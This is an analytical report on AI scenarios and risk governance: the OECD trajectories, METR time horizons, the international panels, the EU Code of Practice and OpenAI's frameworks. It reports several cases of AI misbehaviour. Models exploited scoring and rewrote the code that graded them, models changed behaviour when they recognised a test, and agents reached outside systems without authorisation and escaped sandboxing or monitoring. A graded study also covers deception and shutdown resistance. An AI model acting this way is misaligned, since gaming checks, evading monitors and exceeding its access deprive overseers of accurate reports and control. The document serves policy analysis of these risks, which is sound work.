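A computer search could replace the vote. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that searches for a diverse set of scenarios. An analyst specifies the actors, what they want, what they can do and the current situation. The program then looks for chains of events that are consistent, believable and relevant to the analyst's question, and that lead to a future other than the expected one. It returns one chain for each distinct ending it can reach within a set number of events, and does not rank them by likelihood. Morphological analysis, by comparison, produces end states,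 so someone still has to work out how the world could reach them.

The program's tests covered wars and shipping disruptions, not AI. Given the situation of six countries on 1 January 2021 and a limit of five events, it produced eight endings involving war between five pairs of countries. Three of those pairs had gone to war by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs, Iran–Ukraine and Russia–United States, had not. The program reached the Russia–Ukraine war by an odd route, in which Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia. It missed the factory stoppages that followed attacks on Red Sea shipping, because reaching them in its model took more than five events.

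This is less impressive than a forecast made in 2021 would have been, because Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the six countries after five of them had been at war. They do present it as an illustration, and they used only earlier data for the starting situation. The program would still have kept similar-looking futures from crowding out unusual ones without anyone voting on which were interesting. But to use it for AI, an analyst would have to write down what AI systems, companies and governments can do and what follows from each action. Experts disagree about both, and the program cannot find an event that the analyst has left out.

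### Have the scenarios changed any policy?

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies and that there is regular demand for them. It does not name a policy that a department adopted, dropped or rewrote as a result. Departments may have changed plans without publishing the reason, but the public evidence so far shows only that they used the scenarios, not that doing so affected their decisions.

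The most detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to examine its own strategies. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, and looked at the effects on patients, staff and the fairness of care. It kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, assuming that AI would be highly capable because it thought the important question was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. It then extended these three further into the future to make them more extreme.

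The department may be right about where AI is heading, and it had good reason to focus on the futures that would change healthcare most. But by leaving out both slower scenarios, it missed the chance to test whether its plans would waste money if progress stalled or if patients and staff resisted AI, as many do in Slow Burn. The office gave no probabilities for its five scenarios, and the department in effect set aside two of them, much as Schneider had predicted for climate scenarios.

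### AI as a chronic risk

The scenarios are separate from the national risk assessment, in which British officials do estimate likelihoods. But the government classes AI as a chronic risk, so it does not put AI through the scoring procedure for sudden emergencies such as pandemics.

That classification suits much of what the scenarios describe, including job losses, growing dependence on AI and declining trust in information, but it suits other parts badly. In Open Frontier, AI systems that escape their operators' control cause service outages, even though AI progress has slowed. In Take-Off, a system with hidden goals controls critical systems from 2029 or soon after, which is within the five years the register covers for non-malicious risks. Officials could treat an AI-assisted cyberattack as a version of an ordinary one, but a loss of control may not involve an attacker.

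The office recommends using its scenarios to prepare for unlikely, severe shocks. It gives three examples: safety checks fail because nobody can test a general system in every use, big technology companies fall behind the frontier, and countries unexpectedly all support common safety standards. None of these is an emergency that would require a crisis team to respond within hours.

An official deciding whether to fund a way to shut down a rogue AI system therefore has a detailed story about how one might arise, but no estimate of the likelihood or the damage to weigh against the cost. Officials could start to fill this gap by taking one event from Take-Off, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside server, and writing a reasonable worst case for it. Their likelihood estimate would probably span several of the register's bands, but they could still see which measures are cheap enough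 to be worthwhile across the whole range and which depend on whose estimate is right.

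## International AI panels: the OECD, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Few governments have the staff to build their own AI scenarios, so many will rely on international bodies to judge which futures are plausible. Three international assessments were published in 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, described four trajectories for AI progress. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's 2023 summit, focused on risks from the most capable systems. A new United Nations panel covered a much wider range of risks and benefits. None of the three assigned its own probabilities to the futures it described.

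### The OECD's four trajectories

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) asked how capable the best AI systems might be by 2030. Their working paper, which does not represent the OECD's official views, draws on published research, extrapolated trends, the usual tools of foresight workshops, such as horizon scanning, and interviews with nine technical experts. The experts included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists well known for their warnings about AI, and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Eight worked at universities, one at the UK's AI Security Institute and none at an AI company. An OECD expert group then reviewed the draft scenarios.

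Hobbs and colleagues described each trajectory using nine OECD scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The team also extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

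| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 | 2 |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | 4 | 3 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | 5 | 4 |

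The days in the table are 24-hour days, not working days. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. Their figure of 24 days matches eight doublings of 137 minutes, or about 585 hours of human work, which would take a person more than three months at 40 hours a week. Yet they describe Progress Continues as a future in which AI completes tasks that take a person roughly a month.

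The team also calls the 10% figure assumed in Progress Accelerates "relatively arbitrary". It calculates that AI would reach the same level in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, but in 2034 if each were only 3% faster.

Each trajectory has two variants in which some abilities advance faster than others. In one variant of Progress Continues, AI becomes very capable on a computer but robots barely improve. In another, it reasons well but cannot retain what it learns on the job. The most extreme variant of Progress Accelerates is superintelligence, in which AI surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks.

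### The test for staying in the range

Hobbs and colleagues kept all four trajectories because the evidence was "insufficient to discount" any of them. This is the weak form of the evidence test for plausibility, which excludes a future only if known facts rule it out. They did give reasons to doubt each trajectory. Against Progress Stalls, for example, they argued that researchers would probably find some better algorithms by 2030, and that larger models would still improve somewhat even if the returns were disappointing. These arguments made a complete stall look unlikely but could not rule it out.

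The interviewees mostly expected Progress Slows or Progress Continues. Some also thought that Progress Accelerates, or even superintelligence, was plausible by 2030. Others doubted that AI would match people even within decades, and some considered a halt plausible. Hobbs and colleagues accommodated all these views. When every view is included, interviewing more experts can widen the range of scenarios but cannot narrow it.

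The paper does not report how many of the nine interviewees held each view, so readers cannot tell whether one person or four took superintelligence seriously. Counts would have shown which views were most common, though counts from nine people would be a poor substitute for probabilities, especially since the interviewees had little confidence in their own predictions.

### What METR measured afterwards

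The evidence behind the trajectories ends in October 2025. The most direct way to check them is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR that Hobbs and colleagues used for their software figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI system is expected to succeed at a given rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each AI model about eight times on every task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is much shorter.

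Hobbs and colleagues charted their four trajectories at the 80% level, starting from OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. In the Progress Stalls trajectory, the horizon doubles to 52 minutes and stays there until 2030. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR now estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days) and finds a very similar trend at 80%. At that pace, AI would have passed the 52-minute ceiling in December 2025, before the OECD published the paper.

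Measured 50% time horizons also exceed the trajectories. METR puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, Progress Continues would have reached about four hours by then, and Progress Accelerates less than five. The paper's main text lists GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, possibly a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes. Even from that starting point, no trajectory would have passed about seven hours by that date.

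The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models METR had measured, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours.

METR has found more serious problems with long tasks. When its staff reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, they judged at least 16% illegitimate because the AI had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. They also consider any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by May. Several newer models have no published horizon. METR's data therefore show that AI has passed the software ceiling in Progress Stalls, but not whether progress since the spring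 has continued at the same pace or accelerated.

If the 129-day pace continued from Opus 4.6, AI would reach the two-day level of Progress Slows in late 2026 and the 24-day level of Progress Continues in early 2028, but the pace may slow. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, once companies use a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Hobbs and colleagues similarly expected that in 2026 the computing power used to train models to reason would approach the total available for training. It had been growing about tenfold a year, but after that it could grow only about fourfold a year.

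A stall is still possible, but it would now begin from a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allowed for this, noting that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. Results on software tasks are also weak evidence about robots or social skills. In the data the team used, the length of drive that AI could manage without human intervention doubled only every 20 months. An official who uses the OECD trajectories today should raise the lower bound for software tasks and leave the one for physical tasks roughly unchanged.

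### The International AI Safety Report and the evidence dilemma

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. The report covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do.

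The risks in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report fall into three groups. The first is malicious use, which includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The second is malfunction, from unreliable answers to loss of control. The third covers wider effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The first edition, published in January 2025, also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration. Some of these risks are already happening, so their omission from the second edition is not evidence that they are implausible. But a government that treated the second edition as a complete list would miss them.

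Bengio and colleagues describe disagreement mainly in words rather than numbers. They write that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and that today's systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. An official can learn from this why experts disagree, but not how far apart they are.

For progress up to 2030, they set the OECD's trajectories beside forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The trajectories give the range of possible progress, and the forecasts add probabilities and dates for particular events. The institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence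 exists. If it arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These answers suggest that the typical expert considers Progress Accelerates unlikely by 2030, which the OECD trajectories alone could not show. The experts may be wrong, and the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. It could make this judgment because the experts had given numbers to compare with the results.

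Bengio and colleagues wanted to help officials with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may waste effort on measures that do not work and are hard to remove, but one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The dilemma is more severe for some measures than for others. A temporary reporting rule that costs little needs less evidence than a permanent ban on a type of model. Waiting helps only if better evidence is likely to arrive before the decision has to be made. It may not, since METR's time horizons became unreliable just as AI began to complete tasks that take a person more than a working day.

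Governments can shorten the wait for evidence by getting better access. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that AI models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. The panel recommends more realistic tests, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release. These measures would make waiting more useful, though they would not remove the dilemma.

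### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but two of its members come from the United States, the same number as from China. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They come from all five UN regional groups and include specialists in ethics and policy as well as computer science. They elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

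The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, before a meeting of governments in Geneva. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026) press release.

The UN panel covered many more subjects than the International AI Safety Report. Its members discuss cyberattacks and loss of control, but also sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encourage suicidal users, electricity and water use, and AI systems that work badly in most of the world's languages. They say they concentrated on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but don't explain how they judged which were most pressing. The General Assembly had excluded military uses of AI from the panel's scope, which also leaves out part of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A plan for a deliberate epidemic would still need to cover attacks by both states and private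 groups.

The panel's account of future progress is narrower than the OECD's. It lists short-, medium- and long-term developments, from larger models and early AI agents to systems that improve themselves. The panel mentions shortages of energy and good data as obstacles, but it describes no scenario in which progress stops. A reader could easily take the list for a forecast, though it has no dates or probabilities.

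The panel also does not grade its confidence in individual findings. Members say that the report reflects a "broad consensus" and that nobody has to endorse every point. The most useful guide to their confidence is a list of questions they cannot yet answer firmly, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it helps private groups make biological weapons. For most other findings, readers have to rely on words such as "may" and "likely", and cannot see which members disagreed or why. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement.

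Some of this caution disappeared when the report reached the public. The members had written that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the press release, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said that the risks, including those to "our species", are too high. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to investigate, but it gives little indication of how likely such harm is. Ressa's statement requires a judgment about likelihood that the panel had not published. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reported that Guterres told governments not to wait. That advice resolves the evidence dilemma in favour of early action but does not specify which actions the evidence supports.

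### Can officials use a range without probabilities?

Critics can object that officials learn nothing from scenarios without probabilities that range from AI stalling to AI surpassing people. The objection is largely right for expensive measures, because the choice may depend on how likely Progress Accelerates is. Someone who treats the four trajectories as equally likely will give it a 25% chance and may overspend, while someone who plans only for the interviewees' central expectations may spend nothing.

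The OECD team could reply, much as climate scientists did in 2001, that any probabilities would be spurious. Even without probabilities, officials can look for measures that would help in all four of its trajectories. Because the trajectories include numbers, officials can also compare them with new data and discard those that no longer fit, as they can now do with the software part of Progress Stalls. The UN panel's list of future developments is too vague to check against data in this way.

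Assigning probabilities to the four trajectories would still leave much uncertainty about AI's effects. The UN panel cites a large survey in which economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters estimated the effect of AI on productivity. The median estimate for annual growth in American productivity was about 1.2% by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Respondents disagreed mostly about what would happen within each scenario, especially how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about which scenario would occur. An official planning for unemployment would therefore still face most of the uncertainty after learning how capable AI will be.

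Still, the panels could also report how many experts expect each trajectory, along with rough probabilities like those the Forecasting Research Institute already collects. Otherwise officials will supply their own probabilities, as Schneider warned about climate scenarios.

### The same experts in several bodies

All three bodies think that AI could advance very quickly, and the Safety Report and the UN panel also treat loss of control as a risk, but they did not reach these views independently. Bengio was one of the OECD's nine interviewees, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. In the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs and colleagues thank five of the Safety Report's writers, including Clare and Prunkl, for their input. According to its summary page, the paper then contributed to the Safety Report, which the UN panel cites for the evidence dilemma.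 The OECD team and the UN panel both rely on METR's time horizons, so an error in METR's tasks would affect both.

Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people know the subject well. The UN panel brought in many people who had no part in the OECD paper, and its attention to neglected languages and poorer countries suggests that they influenced its work. But an official who reads all three reports should not count them as three independent confirmations. A better check would be to ask experts who doubt rapid progress to review the evidence separately, and to publish their estimates beside the panel's before the two groups discuss them.

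## Which AI risks companies must plan for: the EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's framework

The international panels described possible futures and left others to decide what to do about them. European law requires the companies that build the most advanced AI to assess certain risks, and several of these companies have also written rules for themselves. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both list what a company must do about risks judged plausible.

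A company left to itself has too little reason to prepare, because most of the victims of a disaster would be outsiders. Suppose a measure costs 2 and would prevent a loss to society of 50, of which the company would bear only 5. The measure is worthwhile for society if the probability of disaster is above 4%, but for the company only if it is above 40%. A legal duty or an agreement among rivals can narrow this gap.

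### The EU's four compulsory risks

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". To count as systemic, a risk must meet three conditions:

- It is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
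- It can spread at scale from the developer to the businesses and people who use the model.

"Reasonably foreseeable" serves the same purpose here as "plausible" does in scenario planning. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but, unlike British risk assessments, sets no minimum probability.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's part on systemic risk. The experts worked for nine months and revised the text after comments from companies, civil society and other experts. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, and warned that the Act's threshold for computing power might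 soon cover hundreds of models.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** a model helps people carry out attacks or cause accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses a model to distort the behaviour or beliefs of many people, for example during an election.

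Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start from the broad kinds of harm named in the Act and list the risks their model could pose, using research, past incidents and experience with similar models. They then decide which of these risks are systemic by considering characteristics such as whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities, how fast it would spread and whether anyone could reverse the damage. The code also commits signatories to the precautionary principle. Where data are too poor for a full assessment, they should consider where current research and adoption are heading, so they cannot dismiss a risk merely because today's models are too weak to cause it.

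People disagreed about the list from the beginning. The first draft, in November 2024, had six types of risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The drafters published a third version in March 2025, after a review of comments on the second that Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as thorough. By then the compulsory list had shrunk to four, and discrimination was among the further risks that companies might consider. Civil-society groups objected that this made fundamental rights optional. Some companies complained that the code demanded too much, and Meta refused to sign the final version, arguing that it went beyond the Act.

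The drafters left discrimination off the compulsory list for a legal reason: simple software can discriminate too, so the risk is not obviously specific to the most advanced models. That does not make it less likely or less serious than the four risks on the list. The final code requires companies to look for further risks, but each company judges its own results, so one that would rather not find discrimination has some room to avoid finding it.

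### From a risk to a test

Signatories write risk scenarios for each systemic risk. These are narrower than the British government's scenarios for 2030, because each one follows a single route from a model to a harm and does not describe the rest of the world. This narrowness helps turn a vague worry, such as bioterrorism, into specific tasks that a model either can or cannot help with. In its tests for biological weapons, for example, OpenAI divides the making of a weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists then write questions about each stage, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong.

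According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company next estimates how likely and severe each risk is and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses it again, and repeats this until every risk is acceptable. Companies set their own risk tiers and criteria for what is acceptable.

Companies also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Regulators can later compare these estimates with what happened. A company whose models repeatedly reach new tiers sooner than it estimated should probably prepare earlier.

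### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI "tracks" a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Tracking means testing major new models for the capability and preparing safeguards for two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

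OpenAI has not published how it judged each risk against each criterion. The last two columns of the table apply the criteria to one risk the company kept in 2025 and one it dropped, using its stated reasons where it gave any.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological weapons (kept) | Persuasion (dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | A model coaches a novice through making a known pathogen | A model runs a manipulation campaign, though the path to mass death is indirect |
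| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Questions and tasks for each stage of making a weapon | Researchers can test whether a model changes minds, but not easily what follows in society |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Millions of deaths in the worst case | Does not meet the definition, in OpenAI's view |
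| Net new | Not achievable at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of person with the tools of 2021 | Novices lacked an expert to guide them | Doubtful, since governments and parties already run such campaigns |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it | Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen | Doubtful, since the harm usually builds up slowly |

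OpenAI calls a risk "plausible" if someone can give a coherent causal account of how it could happen. Almost any danger passes this test, so OpenAI rules out risks mainly through the other four criteria.

OpenAI said that persuasion needs society-wide solutions, and that it would handle the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for society to respond does not excuse OpenAI from responding too. He pointed to the old framework's "Critical" level for persuasion, which described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Such a model could clearly cause severe harm.

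OpenAI seems to have judged persuasion by existing influence campaigns, whereas its "Critical" threshold for biology describes abilities that no model had in 2025. Mowshowitz therefore has the stronger argument, at least for keeping persuasion as what OpenAI calls a "research category", which commits the company to little more than studying the risk and developing tests.

OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category in 2025. It explained that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and special equipment, and that much of the knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This is a sensible reason for a company to leave the testing to governments. As a general rule, though, choosing risks by whether they can be measured can exclude grave dangers that are hard to measure.

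Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories in the new version of OpenAI's framework, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were concerned. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

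### How the law restored a dropped risk

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with the EU code and a California law on advanced AI. It covers the same four risks as the code, so OpenAI's list again includes manipulation, and nuclear weapons fall within a compulsory category. It also sets a far lower bar for severity, counting any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

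OpenAI has done little about manipulation, though, beyond adding it to the list. It estimates probability and severity for the other three risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not described any tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. This may be true of influence campaigns, which depend on who runs them and how, but relying on monitoring also means that OpenAI could release a much more persuasive model before anyone had measured how persuasive it was.

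### Which version applies now

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still seems to be in force. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to revise the framework but does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. It was still using the 2025 framework's levels on 5 November, when it released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws and rated it "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

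That rating is awkward for OpenAI because in 2025 it wrote that it would halt development at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In 2026 it tightened its controls, paused work that did not meet them and limited the new model to vetted customers. But it described those controls in separate posts, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they meet the standard the framework called for.

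The posts have changed the company's practice considerably. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was writing a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It also recommends training the most advanced models without live internet access.

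On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI justified common standards partly on the grounds that its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden and may lose customers to rivals that carry on.

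In 2025 OpenAI mostly asked what a model could help someone do. By late 2026 it was also asking whether its staff could control the model while building it.

### Had the companies planned for agents that break out?

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing reached the systems of outside organisations without authorisation. OpenAI acknowledged its own case in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

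OpenAI had identified this danger more than a year earlier. In the cybersecurity section of its April 2025 framework, it warned that a model able to act alone for long periods might evade monitoring or bypass sandboxing, which isolates software from other systems. OpenAI would then be less able to track all other risks. It required safeguards against misaligned models once it was using a "High" model internally on a large scale.

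But OpenAI tracked cybersecurity mainly as a capability attackers might misuse. It placed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in its research categories, which have no thresholds of their own. It also tied most of its safeguards to deployment, but a model can escape during testing before deployment. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it had focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools.

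The EU code requires signatories to plan for loss of control, and it covers development as well as release. In its May 2026 document, OpenAI defined loss of control to include a model that evades its developer's controls. But it described most of its tiers for that risk as exploratory, and said its procedures applied to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

So the companies had listed the risk but failed to protect the place where it arose. Heather Hallett found that British officials had made a similar mistake before Covid-19, when they did not connect their risk assessments to what the country could actually do. A longer list of risks would not have helped in either case. The companies would have done better to ask which safeguard would stop each risk at each stage of a model's life, and who had checked that the safeguard worked.

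The severity criterion creates another difficulty, because a breach that kills nobody falls far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties but can show that a safeguard against something much worse does not work. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring companies to track and report serious incidents.

### Safeguards for a danger that nobody could rule out

Companies have also acted before they had evidence of a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same in July with its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI describes this as a general practice in its governance document. If the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having done so, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

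In a randomised trial, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) later tested how much such models help novices with laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Of the 153 participants, some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

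The trial cannot show that the companies overreacted. So few people finished that one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other would have reversed the order. The interval for single tasks also includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

The width of the interval affects whether safeguards are worth their cost. Suppose novices have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe without AI and the damage would be 10,000 units, for an expected loss of 10. Suppose also that safeguards costing 5 units would remove all the extra risk from AI. If AI multiplies the chance by 1.4, it adds 4 to the expected loss, and the safeguards cost more than they save. If it multiplies the chance by 2.62, it adds about 16, and the safeguards save about three times their cost. The break-even point is 1.5, well inside the interval. An attack may also require several difficult tasks in a row. If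 AI's effects on the tasks multiplied, a factor of 1.4 per task would become 2.7 over three tasks. The trial found no such effect on the full sequence, but it had too few successes to rule one out.

The companies also made their decisions in the middle of 2025, when models did well on written biology tests but nobody had results from a large trial of how novices performed in a laboratory. They could loosen the safeguards later if the danger proved small, though the experience of recombinant DNA suggests that someone has to make a point of checking. We don't know how often the safeguards obstruct legitimate biologists, but unless they do so often, the decision was probably reasonable.

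The trial still shows that the models of 2025 probably did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the stronger models of late 2026, which are the ones a company needs to know about before removing its safeguards now.

The same rule can be much more expensive to follow. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company was following its earlier approach to biology, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That month OpenAI also disclosed that it had stopped some training for two weeks, and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Later evidence supported its caution about cybersecurity in general, though not about Astra in particular. CNA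 reported that by November OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity.

### Grading the evidence for loss of control

Loss of control is the hardest of the four EU risks to assess because no serious case exists to study. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight properties that theorists think an AI system would need to escape control, and grades 19 experimental studies of them. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 ratings.

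Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated the study on each question as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and settled differences by majority vote. They classed a study as "speculative" if it had even one "insufficient" rating. Otherwise, depending on the result, they classed the property as weakly plausible or weakly implausible if most ratings were "caution", and as highly plausible or highly implausible if most were "reasonable". They then combined the studies of each property and checked how stricter or more lenient raters might have changed the outcome.

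| Property | What it means | Ratings | Strict | Main grade | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without human direction | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself and keeping the copies running | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
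| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how training scores it | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
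| Strategic deception | Misleading people to achieve a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They did not calculate this from the eight grades, because nobody knows how the properties would combine.

Uuk and colleagues use the phrase for evidence that points towards a danger but has serious weaknesses. It is easy to misread as "unlikely", but they state that it is not an estimate of probability. In one experiment on reward hacking, for example, models that had learned to exploit simple flaws in their training sometimes went on to rewrite the code that scored them. They did so in less than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can do this, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately built tasks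 that were easy to cheat on.

No study earned a "reasonable" mark for whether its results would hold in the real world. Perhaps none ever will for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would let a model copy itself freely across the internet as a test. Biologists who study mirror bacteria have the same problem. A grade based on the quality of evidence may therefore stay low even if the danger is great, and a regulator who waits for a "highly plausible" grade before acting could end up never acting.

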